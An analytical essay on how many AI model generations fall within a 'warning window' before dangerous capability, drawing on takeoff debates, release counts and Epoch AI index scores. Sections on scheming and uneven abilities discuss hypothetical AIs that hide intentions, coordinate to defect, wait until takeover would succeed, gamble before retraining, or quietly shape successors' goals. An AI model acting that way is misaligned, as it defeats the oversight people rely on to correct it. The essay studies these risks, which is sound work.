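# How many AI model generations fit between a visible failure and danger

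## What a warning window is and why model generations matter to it

Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) make progress one model at a time, training, testing and releasing a system, then starting on the next some months later. Many people who worry about losing control of such systems expect that an AI will first misbehave in a way that somebody notices and that does little damage, and that developers or governments will then change course before a system arrives that nobody could stop. Writers on AI safety call such an event a warning shot. The number of possible warning shots depends partly on how many models come between the first noticeable trouble and the point of no return.

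A *visible failure* is misbehaviour by an AI that people detect and recognise as misbehaviour. If engineers mistake it for an ordinary bug, nobody has been warned. The *danger level* is the capability at which nobody could any longer contain or correct an AI that acted against its developers. The *warning window* is the range of capability between the first level that produces visible failures and the danger level, or the time that progress takes to cross that range. Its width in capability is W. A *generation* is a model clearly more capable than its predecessor, though which releases qualify depends on the counting rule. The *release interval* is the time between one generation and the next, and the *step*, written J, is the gain in capability between them, measured on the same scale as W. A *skip* occurs when no model lands inside the window. The last model before the window is then too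 weak to fail visibly and the next is already at or past the danger level, so no warning is possible.

Nobody knows where the window begins or ends, and capability is not really a single number, so the argument is conditional. If a window exists and has some width, the size of the capability step between generations limits how many models can fall inside it.

### A smooth curve and a staircase

AI capability can rise at the same average rate either smoothly or in steps. A smooth rise passes through every level and spends a little while near each. In a stepped rise, capability stays flat while one model is the best available, then jumps the day its successor arrives. No system ever exists at the levels in between, so no failure can happen there.

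On a made-up scale, the best AI gains 12 points a year and the warning window runs from 50 to 56. At that average rate, AI crosses the window in six months. If a new generation arrives every two months, each adds 2 points, so models might score 49, 51, 53, 55 and 57, with three inside the window. People can then see failures in three different systems and have two chances to test whether a fix for one still works on the next. If a generation arrives once a year, each adds 12 points. Models scoring 40, 52 and 64 would include one inside the window, while models scoring 45 and 57 would include none, which is a skip. The two yearly cases differ only in where the steps happen to fall, not in the technology.

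Yearly steps in capability make the warning all or nothing, but they don't shorten the average time in the window. A model that lands in the window stays the best available for twelve months, twice as long as smooth progress would take to cross it, while a step that skips the window gives no time. Averaged over all the positions the steps could take, the time is still six months. Large steps also leave less to study even when a model does land in the window, because researchers who spend a year with one misbehaving system learn little about whether their findings carry over to a different one.

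Smooth progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but you still wouldn't want to ski down it. The post discusses a model by Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) and AI that can do all of them. In this smooth forecast, about eighteen model generations would fit between those two points if they came two months apart, and about three if they came a year apart.

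The staircase is also different from a real break in the technology, because the release schedule would produce it even if ability rose perfectly smoothly with effort and computing power. *Continuity assumptions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a "Discrete World" in which such breaks divide systems into sharp categories. For example, systems before a break may be misaligned but unable to deceive competently, while systems after it deceive too well for people to notice. Trends and safety techniques that hold before the break usually fail after it, and there is no clear warning beforehand. Whether AI progress contains such breaks is an empirical question.

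Either kind of step can spoil a warning. According to the forum post *takes on takeoff*, discontinuities matter partly because they may leave less time, or even negative time, between a warning shot and the end. Negative time would mean that the first system to fail visibly is already past the danger level.

### The dispute over gradual and sudden takeoff

The idea grew out of an argument about "takeoff", the passage from AI that is merely useful to AI that far exceeds people. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff would be gradual. He expected very powerful AI to arrive before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years rather than months or decades. The general argument for this view is that a technology that works well usually worked slightly less well a little earlier, because it consists of many small innovations and can do without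 some of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the 2000s, expected something closer to a nuclear chain reaction. In his view, an AI's attempts to improve AI stall until it crosses a threshold, after which each improvement makes the next one possible and the system pulls far ahead of everyone else.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky responded to the essay live in a text chat and then debated it with Christiano. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021), where Yudkowsky works, published the transcript that November. According to the passage they start from, both sides expect very fast progress once superintelligence exists, so they disagree about the period before it. Any warning window would have to fall in that period. Christiano's view implies that there should be a time when AI systems look dangerous but are survivable, while Yudkowsky's implies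 that this time may be very short or absent.

In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen gives Christiano's working definition of slow takeoff as a doubling of economic output over the four years before the first single year in which output doubles. Larsen calls this definition arbitrary and complains that people use it to imply other claims, such as that a slow takeoff means people have woken up to the danger. The complaint also applies to warnings, because the definition doesn't specify whether those four years of fast growth contain a handful of model generations or dozens.

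Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, argued in *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* that a warning shot for deception is unlikely, for reasons unrelated to the size of steps. Training an advanced system costs far more than running it, so he expects organisations to run many copies of one system and competitors to buy or imitate it. If that system is deceptive and its developers miss this in training, all the copies have the same fault. They can easily coordinate, wait, and defect together irreversibly.

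A commenter on *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* objected that this implicitly assumes a discontinuity, because AIs as a group would have to go from hardly deceiving anyone to carrying out a coordinated takeover, with nothing in between. The commenter asked why no incompetent system would try a deceptive plan and get caught first.

Another participant then defended Hubinger's conclusion without assuming a sudden jump in ability. The participant distinguished three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether a takeover would work. If all three grow smoothly but the last two mature first, no AI attempts a takeover until it is likely to succeed, and the first attempt succeeds. The participant compared this to a ship's captain who suspects a mutiny. The crew keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so the captain sees no failed mutiny beforehand,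 even though the crew's strength and loyalty never changed abruptly.

The critic granted this for takeovers but thought it mattered little, because humans deceive one another over small things long before any of them could seize a country, and AIs should be no different. Much of the dispute was therefore about what counts as a warning, and the two ended up distinguishing strong warning shots from weak ones. A strong warning shot is an AI trying to take over the world and failing. A weak one is anything less serious, from a personal assistant falsely claiming not to know how to use a scheduling tool to an AI embezzling money from a company it runs.

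The critic estimated the probability of warnings at several levels of severity, assuming that progress has no discontinuity and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AIs capable of the harm in question do a significant share of the work. The estimates were 95% for minor damage, 90% for acts comparable to ordinary crimes, 60% for major harm that would be huge news and 20% for a failed takeover. These are one person's guesses, and the critic gave the last mostly because they could not rule out the possibility. The defender agreed that weak warnings were likely and conceded that the absence of even the most minor warnings would probably point to a discontinuity.

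The remaining disagreement is about how people would react to weak warnings. The defender expected them to become moderately more cautious, and the critic expected a major increase in caution. They also had different standards for what counts as a warning. The defender required that somebody die or that millions of dollars be lost, while the critic required only evidence that could create consensus among experts, which a failure caught in training might provide. Visible failure, as defined above, includes both weak and strong warning shots, but the count of generations can differ enormously between them. For example, a dozen models might be able to produce a weak warning even if none could produce a strong one.

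*Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 web page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees with the defender and goes further. It argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, so systems weak enough to be safe may never do anything unambiguously alarming. It also argues that people get used to escape attempts when each is only slightly more competent than the last. If a terrorist used AI to build a bioweapon, AI companies could blame the disaster on who had the technology and ask to go faster. This argument is about how people react, and its main precedent is COVID, which did not lead to a ban on the riskiest virus research. It gives more reason to doubt that a warning would help than to doubt that one will come.

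### Why the window might be narrow whatever the steps

Two further arguments suggest that W itself is small, in which case even frequent small steps would not help much. Both concern scheming, in which an AI hides its intentions from its developers while pursuing goals they would reject.

The first argument starts from what developers do when they catch scheming. They stop using the model, train the behaviour away, or show the AI that they caught it, which makes scheming look not worth the risk. Any scheming that lasts is therefore scheming that works, and it should first appear at roughly the capability where it succeeds. This reasoning has some merit, but each catch is itself a warning, at least to the developers. The argument mainly predicts that warnings will be brief and will happen inside companies. It also raises a worse problem, which is that training against scheming may only make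 the AI better at hiding it, and from outside this can look the same as removing it.

Under the other argument's assumptions, every schemer above capability level X can reliably lie in wait undetected, and AIs become able to take over at a much higher level Y. Researchers can then study only the schemers below X, but their methods have to keep working all the way to Y. Schemers well below X are poor stand-ins for those above it, because a system that has trouble hiding probably differs in other ways from one that doesn't. Schemers just below X are better stand-ins but are hard to catch. The usable warning window therefore ends at X, not at the danger level Y. On the made-up scale, with X at 52 and Y at 56, the models at 53 and 55 no longer provide a warning, so the count falls from three to one.

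How much weight this deserves depends on whether a model that cannot yet take over would be content to let a later model do it. Sceptics find it far-fetched that one generation would turn covert, care only about taking over, identify with models that do not exist yet, and wait several generations on their behalf. They expect the tendency to act covertly to change gradually, if at all, from model to model, and to be observable well before superintelligence. One reply is that AIs with sufficiently similar goals might not mind which of them wins. Researchers could partly test this by building schemers that do not share goals, since those should be more willing to take risks or accept deals.

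### Clumsy failures from uneven abilities

The best reason to expect early failures is that AI abilities are uneven. A system can be highly competent in one domain and weak in another, and avoiding early failure takes several abilities at once: deceiving people, judging one's own strength, and knowing when to hold back. A model that is good at deception but poor at judging its chances will act too soon. It may misread a constraint or overrate itself in an unfamiliar situation, and then fail where people can see it. Also, among many systems that might act, the first to do so will tend to be those that most overestimate their odds, unless they correct for that bias, as careful bidders at an auction do.

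Developers retrain and replace models often, which also gives a misaligned model a reason to gamble now if it expects to lose its place or its goals before it is strong enough to win. Hubinger replies that the successor will probably have similar goals, so the older model has less to lose by waiting. A model that believed it could shape its successor's goals might do that quietly instead. But if the pressure to gamble is real, a short release interval helps by putting more models in the window and giving each of them less time to wait.

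## What counts as a generation and how often one arrives

The number of chances for a warning that frequent releases provide depends on which releases count as generations. Between July 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI released at least 17 models, but only one had a newly trained base model, if press reports are right. Generations arrive about every three weeks if all 17 releases count, but about once a year if only new base models do.

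### Why gains arrive together

Developers make a large language model in two main stages. First, in pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that text well. This takes weeks or months on thousands of chips and produces a base model. Then, in post-training, they train the base model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings, and tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that passes a test. They then test and release the model, and its weights normally stay fixed until a new version replaces it.

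Developing a cutting-edge model now costs billions of dollars, and according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) only five companies have been able to spend that much. Because of the expense, companies don't do it often. Researchers keep finding improvements between large training runs, but many of these have to wait for the next run. For example, if they find a better way to filter training data in March and a more efficient design in June, and the next run starts in July, users get both when its model comes out.

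AI labs also time releases to hold market share, secure corporate customers or shape investors' expectations, according to Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner. Sullivan (2026) quotes him in a Fast Company article that the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat carried in Arabic. A developer may therefore hold back a finished model or rush out a minor one, and in either case the sequence of public releases differs from the progress inside the company.

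### What smooths the steps, and what raises capability between them

Developers try new ideas on small models before they risk a large run on them, so an idea rarely goes from nothing to full strength in one release. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were probably the biggest publicly known advance of 2024. OpenAI reportedly had a prototype by November 2023 but didn't release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September 2024. Small trials don't always make the public steps smaller, because ideas that work may still have to wait for the next large run, and several can accumulate before then.

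Further training of an existing base model smooths progress more directly. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and versions 5.1 to 5.4 over the next seven months. According to *The AI Landscape* (Jordamøn, 2026), these versions added more post-training to the same base model. Post-training is cheaper and faster than building a new base model, so a developer can release improvements as soon as they are ready.

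Developers also release models at different times. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) noted that GPT-5.5 came out one week after Anthropic's latest model. If four developers each release one flagship a year, at evenly spaced dates, a new flagship arrives every three months, although each company's own flagships are still a year apart.

Capability can rise without a new model. One way is to improve the software around the model. Second Thoughts describes "agent harnesses" such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which break a large project into a series of tasks that a model can handle. A better harness lets the same weights finish longer projects. Better prompts and further training of a model already in use also help. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an analysis in which single improvements of these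 kinds often raised performance in particular domains as much as training with five times the computation, and occasionally as much as training with closer to a hundred times.

Another way is to spend more computation on each answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5.5 scores 158.6, and GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same day, scores 161.3. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* describes Pro as a variant with extended reasoning. Users of most current models can also choose how long the model reasons before it answers. Epoch AI's table gives GPT-5.5 the same score at its lowest and highest settings, so the index doesn't show how changing the setting affects performance.

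A model can become slightly more capable after release, even though its weights stay the same. One that was just below the warning window on release day could enter it months later because somebody built a better harness. Counting models would miss these extra chances for a warning. A safety test from release day can also go out of date for the same reason.

### Four counting rules

People usually estimate how often a new generation arrives by counting one of four things: every release, every new flagship from one developer, every new record on a general index, or every newly trained base model. The resulting estimates differ by a factor of about thirty.

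Counting every release gives the shortest intervals. *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (Baykar, 2026) reports one release every 17.4 days across the industry in 2023, every 6.6 days in 2024 and every 4.3 days in 2025. One person compiled the dataset, and its totals depend on which models Baykar chose to track. As a check on the two leading developers, Epoch AI's table lists at least 17 models from OpenAI and nine from Anthropic with release dates between July 2025 and June 2026, or one every two weeks combined. OpenAI released its 17 models on ten different days. Four of them are "mini" or "nano" versions, which are smaller and cheaper than the flagship, and two are open-weight models that anyone can download.

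Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a later newspaper article in Hindi, uses a similar rule and counts 44 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, 12 of them in the last six weeks. It attributes 14 of the 44 to OpenAI. *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), which counts only frontier or flagship models and major version changes, finds 11 from OpenAI in the three and a half years to June 2026. A reader who saw both figures without the counting rules might think that OpenAI's release rate had risen about fivefold.

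Counting only a developer's flagships leaves out the small versions. In the twelve months to June 2026, OpenAI released six flagships, or five without the coding model: GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex, 5.4 and 5.5. Anthropic also released six: Claude Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, then Claude Fable 5. Each company averaged about one every two months, but the gaps varied widely. Anthropic let 111 days pass between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 and only 12 between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

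Most press reports of an accelerating release schedule rest on this kind of count. Sullivan put Anthropic's average interval between releases at 46 days in the first half of 2026 and 26 days in the second half up to late September. OpenAI's went from 46 days to 51. The Arabic text describes both changes as a faster pace, but OpenAI's releases slowed down. These averages cover eight models at Anthropic and six at OpenAI, so moving a single release by a few weeks would change them noticeably.

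More usefully, Sullivan found that the time between wholly new flagships hardly changed during 2026 at either company. Much of the increase in releases came from repackaged versions of an earlier flagship, often at a new price. A company can turn one finished model into several cheaper or more specialised ones for different customers, so the pace of product launches is a poor guide to how fast the underlying technology is advancing.

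Pooling several developers shortens the interval again. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counted 12 flagship models from seven labs in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026, when one arrived every eight days on average. The pooled count includes models from developers well behind the leaders, so it reflects how crowded the industry is more than how often capability reaches a new level.

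Counting records on a general index deals with that problem, because a model counts only if it beats every earlier one. GPT-4 took the lead on the ECI when OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 and kept it for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 new leaders up to June 2026. The median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 had the longest since GPT-4, at 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports the same finding as 17 changes of lead and adds that the jumps between leaders have become faster but smaller.

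The dates and scores in Epoch AI's table put seven of those changes in the twelve months to June 2026. The new leaders were GPT-5 in August, GPT-5 Pro in October, Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November, GPT-5.2 Pro in December, GPT-5.3-Codex in February, GPT-5.4 Pro in March and GPT-5.5 Pro in April. Six of the seven came from OpenAI, so other companies' out-of-phase releases did less to smooth the record in that year than one might expect. (The table has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and gave only to selected partners.)

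Epoch AI acknowledges a weakness in this rule, which counts any increase as a change of leader even when the difference is within the margin of error. For example, GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by half a point, but the 90%-style ranges around both scores span about nine or ten points.

A stricter rule would ignore gains of less than three points, which would come closer to the definition of a generation as a model clearly better than its predecessor. Only Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro would then count after GPT-5, making three new generations in the eight and a half months from August to April. The count also depends on the index. On the one Baykar uses, 27 models have taken the outright lead.

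Counting newly trained base models gives the longest intervals. The Next Web and Jordamøn both report that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, which came out about fourteen months earlier, in February 2025. Neither report quotes OpenAI as saying so. Axios quotes OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman calling GPT-5.5 "a new class of intelligence", which fits the claim, but companies often say such things at launches.

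Outsiders find this rule the hardest to apply, because version numbers don't show how much a model has changed. Jordamøn notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 came with a redesigned tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units a model reads. Changing a tokenizer usually takes substantial retraining, so Opus 4.7 may have differed from Opus 4.6 more than the version number suggests.

| Counting rule | July 2025 to June 2026 | Average interval |
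|---|---|---|
| Every release | At least 26 (17 OpenAI, 9 Anthropic) | Two weeks |
| New flagships of one developer | 6 at OpenAI, 6 at Anthropic | Two months |
| New records on the ECI | 7 | Seven and a half weeks |
| New base models | 1 reported at OpenAI | Fourteen months since the last |

Epoch AI also counts models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. It estimates that xAI's Grok-3 became the first to exceed 10^26 operations in February 2025, and it projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Although these counts help regulators estimate how many models a law with that threshold would cover, they can't be used to count generations. The threshold stays fixed as the frontier advances, so most of the 200 would be behind the best models of their day.

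### Which rule suits which question

Whether a skip happens depends on the models that set new records. Until a model reaches the warning window, all models are below it, so the first to land in the window or pass over it must set a new record. Whether that model lands inside doesn't depend on how many weaker models other companies released that year. This reasoning only works with an index that tracks the abilities relevant to losing control, which the ECI may not do well.

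However, counting only record-setting models undercounts the chances for a warning once the window has opened. Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0 on the ECI, 0.3 points less than GPT-5.5 Pro, so it never set a record. But it came from a different company with different training methods, so it could fail in ways that GPT-5.5 Pro doesn't. Counting each developer's wholly new flagships gives a better estimate of the number of distinct systems in which people might see a failure.

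A repackaged model adds few new warnings. If a company makes a faster, cheaper version of a flagship that behaves well in tests, the cheaper version will probably behave much the same. The clearest case is a pair like Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Counting them as two generations would double the apparent number of warnings, even though there is only one system to learn from. A cheaper version can still expose a failure that the flagship already had, because far more people use it and for more kinds of work.

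New base models matter most for whether earlier findings still hold. Researchers who studied a fault in GPT-5 had some reason to expect it in GPT-5.4, if the two share a foundation, and less reason to expect it in GPT-5.5. Anyone worried about a new kind of misbehaviour therefore has most reason to watch new base models, and on the reported dates OpenAI released one in the twelve months.

Post-training can also change behaviour a great deal, so models that share a base shouldn't be treated as the same system. Training on long tasks with checkable results can teach a model to pursue goals more persistently, or to cheat on the check, even if its base hasn't changed. How much misbehaviour comes from pretraining and how much from post-training is an open question, and the right count for this purpose is probably between the number of base models and the number of flagships.

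### Whether training time sets a floor

The best-developed work on the length of training runs, *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), gives an upper limit on run length, not a minimum time between generations. It argued that a run that starts later will overtake a very long one because it uses better chips and algorithms, and it put the longest sensible run at 14 to 15 months.

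In a simplified version of the argument, a training run must finish on a fixed date, lasts L years, and uses the chips and methods available when it starts. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the useful work the run does is proportional to L × e^(−gL). A longer run has more time but older technology, and it does the most useful work when L = 1/g. In a later update, Epoch AI estimated that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold a year. Those rates give g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40, and an L of about 0.71 years. Epoch AI's own median estimate is 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

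Epoch AI found that training time for the largest language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Longer runs tend to lengthen the gaps between base models. If the trend continues, training time would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, growth in training has to come from using more chips at once.

None of this stops a developer from making shorter runs. With twice the chips, the same amount of training takes roughly half as long, as long as the chips work together efficiently. A developer can also start one run before the last has finished. If the total supply of chips is fixed, either choice leaves less computation for each run, so generations arrive more often but with smaller gains. The supply of chips therefore limits the combination of the time between generations and the size of each gain, but doesn't fix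 either one.

Better algorithms can also shorten training runs. Forethought considers the months needed to train each generation one of two main obstacles to very fast progress once AI has automated AI research, and concludes that developers could plausibly get around it. It estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every six months. At that rate, a result that takes an eight-month run today would take four months on the same chips half a year later, and two months after a year. So far developers have mostly used these gains to build stronger models, which is why runs have lengthened, but a company racing to improve its systems could use them to finish runs sooner.

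Post-training requires a much shorter minimum gap between releases, if it requires one at all. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 just 28 days apart. OpenAI's reported fourteen-month gap between base models is well above the 8.6 months that Epoch AI calculates as the longest sensible training run, so something besides pretraining must account for part of the gap. At today's scale, training time probably keeps a single developer from producing a much larger base model every few weeks, but it doesn't prevent another developer from releasing one a week later.

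### How the interval compares with the time an evaluation takes

A model's failure in the warning window serves as a warning only once somebody notices it, and careful testing takes time. Automated benchmarks are quick. By 8 July 2026, when *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the finding about GPT-4's long lead, Epoch AI's table already had a score for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. The score therefore took about three weeks at most, though it draws partly on developers' own results. Learning how a model behaves in real work takes longer. According to Axios, a group of Nvidia employees tested GPT-5.5 as customers for several weeks before the company gave it to the rest of its staff.

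An independent evaluation for dangerous behaviour is harder than either. The evaluators have to build tasks in which a model could misbehave, run them many times, read long records of what it did, and decide whether an odd result was misconduct or a badly designed task. They also have to consider whether the model behaved well only because it recognised a test. This work has no standard length, so it makes sense to compare several possible lengths with the record of releases.

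In the twelve months to June 2026, the six completed leads on the ECI lasted 61, 42, 23, 56, 28 and 49 days. In all six cases, a three-week evaluation that began on release day would have finished before a new model took the lead. A five-week evaluation would have finished in time in four cases, and a two-month evaluation in only one. In the other five, the two-month evaluation would have produced results about a model that was no longer the most capable available.

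Access before release helps with this. OpenAI collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early-access partners before launch, The Next Web reports. But starting earlier doesn't give evaluators more hours. OpenAI and Anthropic released twelve flagships between them in the twelve months, or one a month. A single team that spends three weeks on each would be busy for about 70% of the year with these two companies alone. A team that spends six weeks on each would fall further behind with every release unless it skipped models or a second team shared the work. Bunched releases make this worse, as in November 2026, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all shipped new flagships within ten days.

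Results about a superseded model are still useful, particularly if its successor has the same base, but they lose most of their value if the successor is already at the danger level. Suppose that the warning window takes six months to cross, and that three models arrive in it: one at the start, one after two months and one after four. The next model reaches the danger level at six months. If an evaluation takes three months and each model has its own team, the results arrive after three, five and seven months, so only the first two sets come in time to give a warning.

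## How large the steps between frontier models have been

From September 2024 to June 2026, a new model set a record on the ECI about every 53 days, beating the previous record by an average of about 2.2 points. The smallest of these twelve steps was 0.3 points and the largest was 6.0. Most were smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. A model that gains an ordinary amount on the index can still improve greatly on a particular task.

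### How the index turns benchmark results into points

A single benchmark can't track AI progress for long, because early models score near zero on it and later ones score near 100%. Epoch AI gets around this by linking many benchmarks through the models that took several of them. It gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

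The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores rise from very low to very high over a narrow range of capability. Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four results, then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit the remaining results.

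Epoch AI sets the size of a point arbitrarily, by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, which came out a little over a year later, at 150. It says that a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This assumes that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve, which determines how many points a rise in score from, say, 27% to 50% is worth. Other curves could fit the results about as well and space the models somewhat differently, so the order of the models is more trustworthy than the exact distances between them.

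A single score also hides differences between fields. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that does as well at mathematics as a typical 160-point model but scores only 155 overall. Epoch AI also calculates a separate index for cyber abilities, which are more relevant to losing control of an AI than most of what the general index's benchmarks test.

### The twelve steps from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5

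The table below lists the reasoning models that set a record when they came out, using Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026. Epoch AI does not publish the steps, so they are calculated from its scores and dates, as are the intervals between records and the averages.

| Model | Release date | ECI score (90% interval) | Step | Days since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 (133.0–138.0) | | |
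| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) | 6.03 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 (142.6–147.3) | 1.96 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 2.43 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 (146.0–151.3) | 0.45 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 (fixed) | 2.49 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 (148.9–152.5) | 0.29 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | 2.77 | 42 |
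| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 (153.0–157.2) | 2.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 (153.7–159.7) | 1.15 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 (156.1–161.2) | 2.33 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 3.16 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 0.77 | 47 |

The twelve steps total 25.8 points over 635 days, an average of 2.15 points every 53 days. Without the step from o1-mini to o1, the average step is 1.8 points.

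The series starts just after an even larger step, when o1-mini raised the record by 6.6 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130.0. The two largest steps on the index since GPT-4 came one after the other in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and together added 12.7 points in six months. For the next year and a half, no step was larger than 3.2 points.

Epoch AI estimates that the record has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Its earlier analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found a one-off jump on three of four measures, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Those three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which are easy to train on because a computer can check the answers. The fourth, in which models get only five attempts at each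 task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Progress on abilities that are harder to check may have come in smaller steps.

A new base model doesn't necessarily bring a large step. GPT-5.5, reportedly OpenAI's first fully retrained base model in fourteen months, scored 2.2 points more than GPT-5.4, an average step. This suggests that the longest gaps between generations need not produce the biggest jumps, but it is only one case, and the gain from a new base can take several more releases to show.

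GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release on 3 September 2026, isn't in that edition of the table. A separate Epoch AI page gives it 167 points, about 4.5 more than Fable 5, which was released 86 days earlier. That would be the largest step since o1. The score is still within the 90% prediction interval of Epoch AI's trend for that date, which was 162.0 to 170.8 around a trend line of 165.3. The step was large partly because the previous record had stood for longer than usual.

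OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, 6.2 percentage points higher on an internal test of long office projects and 9 percentage points higher on a test of scientific work in a terminal. These are percentages on individual tests that OpenAI chose to report, so they can't extend the series of ECI steps.

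### Anthropic's models alone

Steps look larger when they come from one developer, because other companies' models no longer fill in the levels between. For example, Gemini 3 Pro came between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro and split a rise of 4.8 points into two smaller ones. Counting only the models that beat every earlier Anthropic model gives this series, again from Epoch AI's scores:

| Anthropic model | Release date | ECI score | Step |
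|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.5 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.0 | 3.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 22 Oct 2024 | 134.3 | 4.29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 141.8 | 7.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 143.0 | 1.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 144.4 | 1.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 146.9 | 2.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 150.0 | 3.04 |
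| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 155.0 | 5.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 155.9 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 157.7 | 1.80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 4.75 |

The eleven steps averaged 3.3 points and came about 76 days apart. The largest, 7.5 points, was to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. The largest steps on the overall record also came with OpenAI's first reasoning models. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, adds no step because it scored 161.6, slightly below Fable 5.

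Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, has no ECI score, which is the most important gap in the table. If it was about as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic's frontier rose by about 7.5 points in a single step from Opus 4.6, and neither Opus 4.7 nor Opus 4.8 set a record. Nobody can check this from the public scores.

### Why most single steps are smaller than their error

Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty in its scores by resampling the data 500 times and refitting the index to each resample. A 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the resulting scores. For the twelve record-setters that have one, the interval is 4.7 points wide on average, more than twice the average step. GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch AI fixes its score at 150 to set the scale.

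Both models have an interval in ten of the twelve steps, and the intervals overlap in nine of them, all but the step from o1-mini to o1. The other two steps involve GPT-5, whose fixed score falls inside the other model's interval both times.

If the errors in two neighbouring scores were independent, the step between them would be uncertain by about 3.3 points in either direction. Only the 6.0-point step is larger than that. But the errors aren't independent, because the models were tested on many of the same benchmarks and Epoch AI fits all the scores together. If the fit stretches the top of the scale too much, it overrates both GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5, and the gap between them changes much less than either score. So a step can be real even if the intervals overlap, but a lead of less than a point is weak evidence that one model is better than the other.

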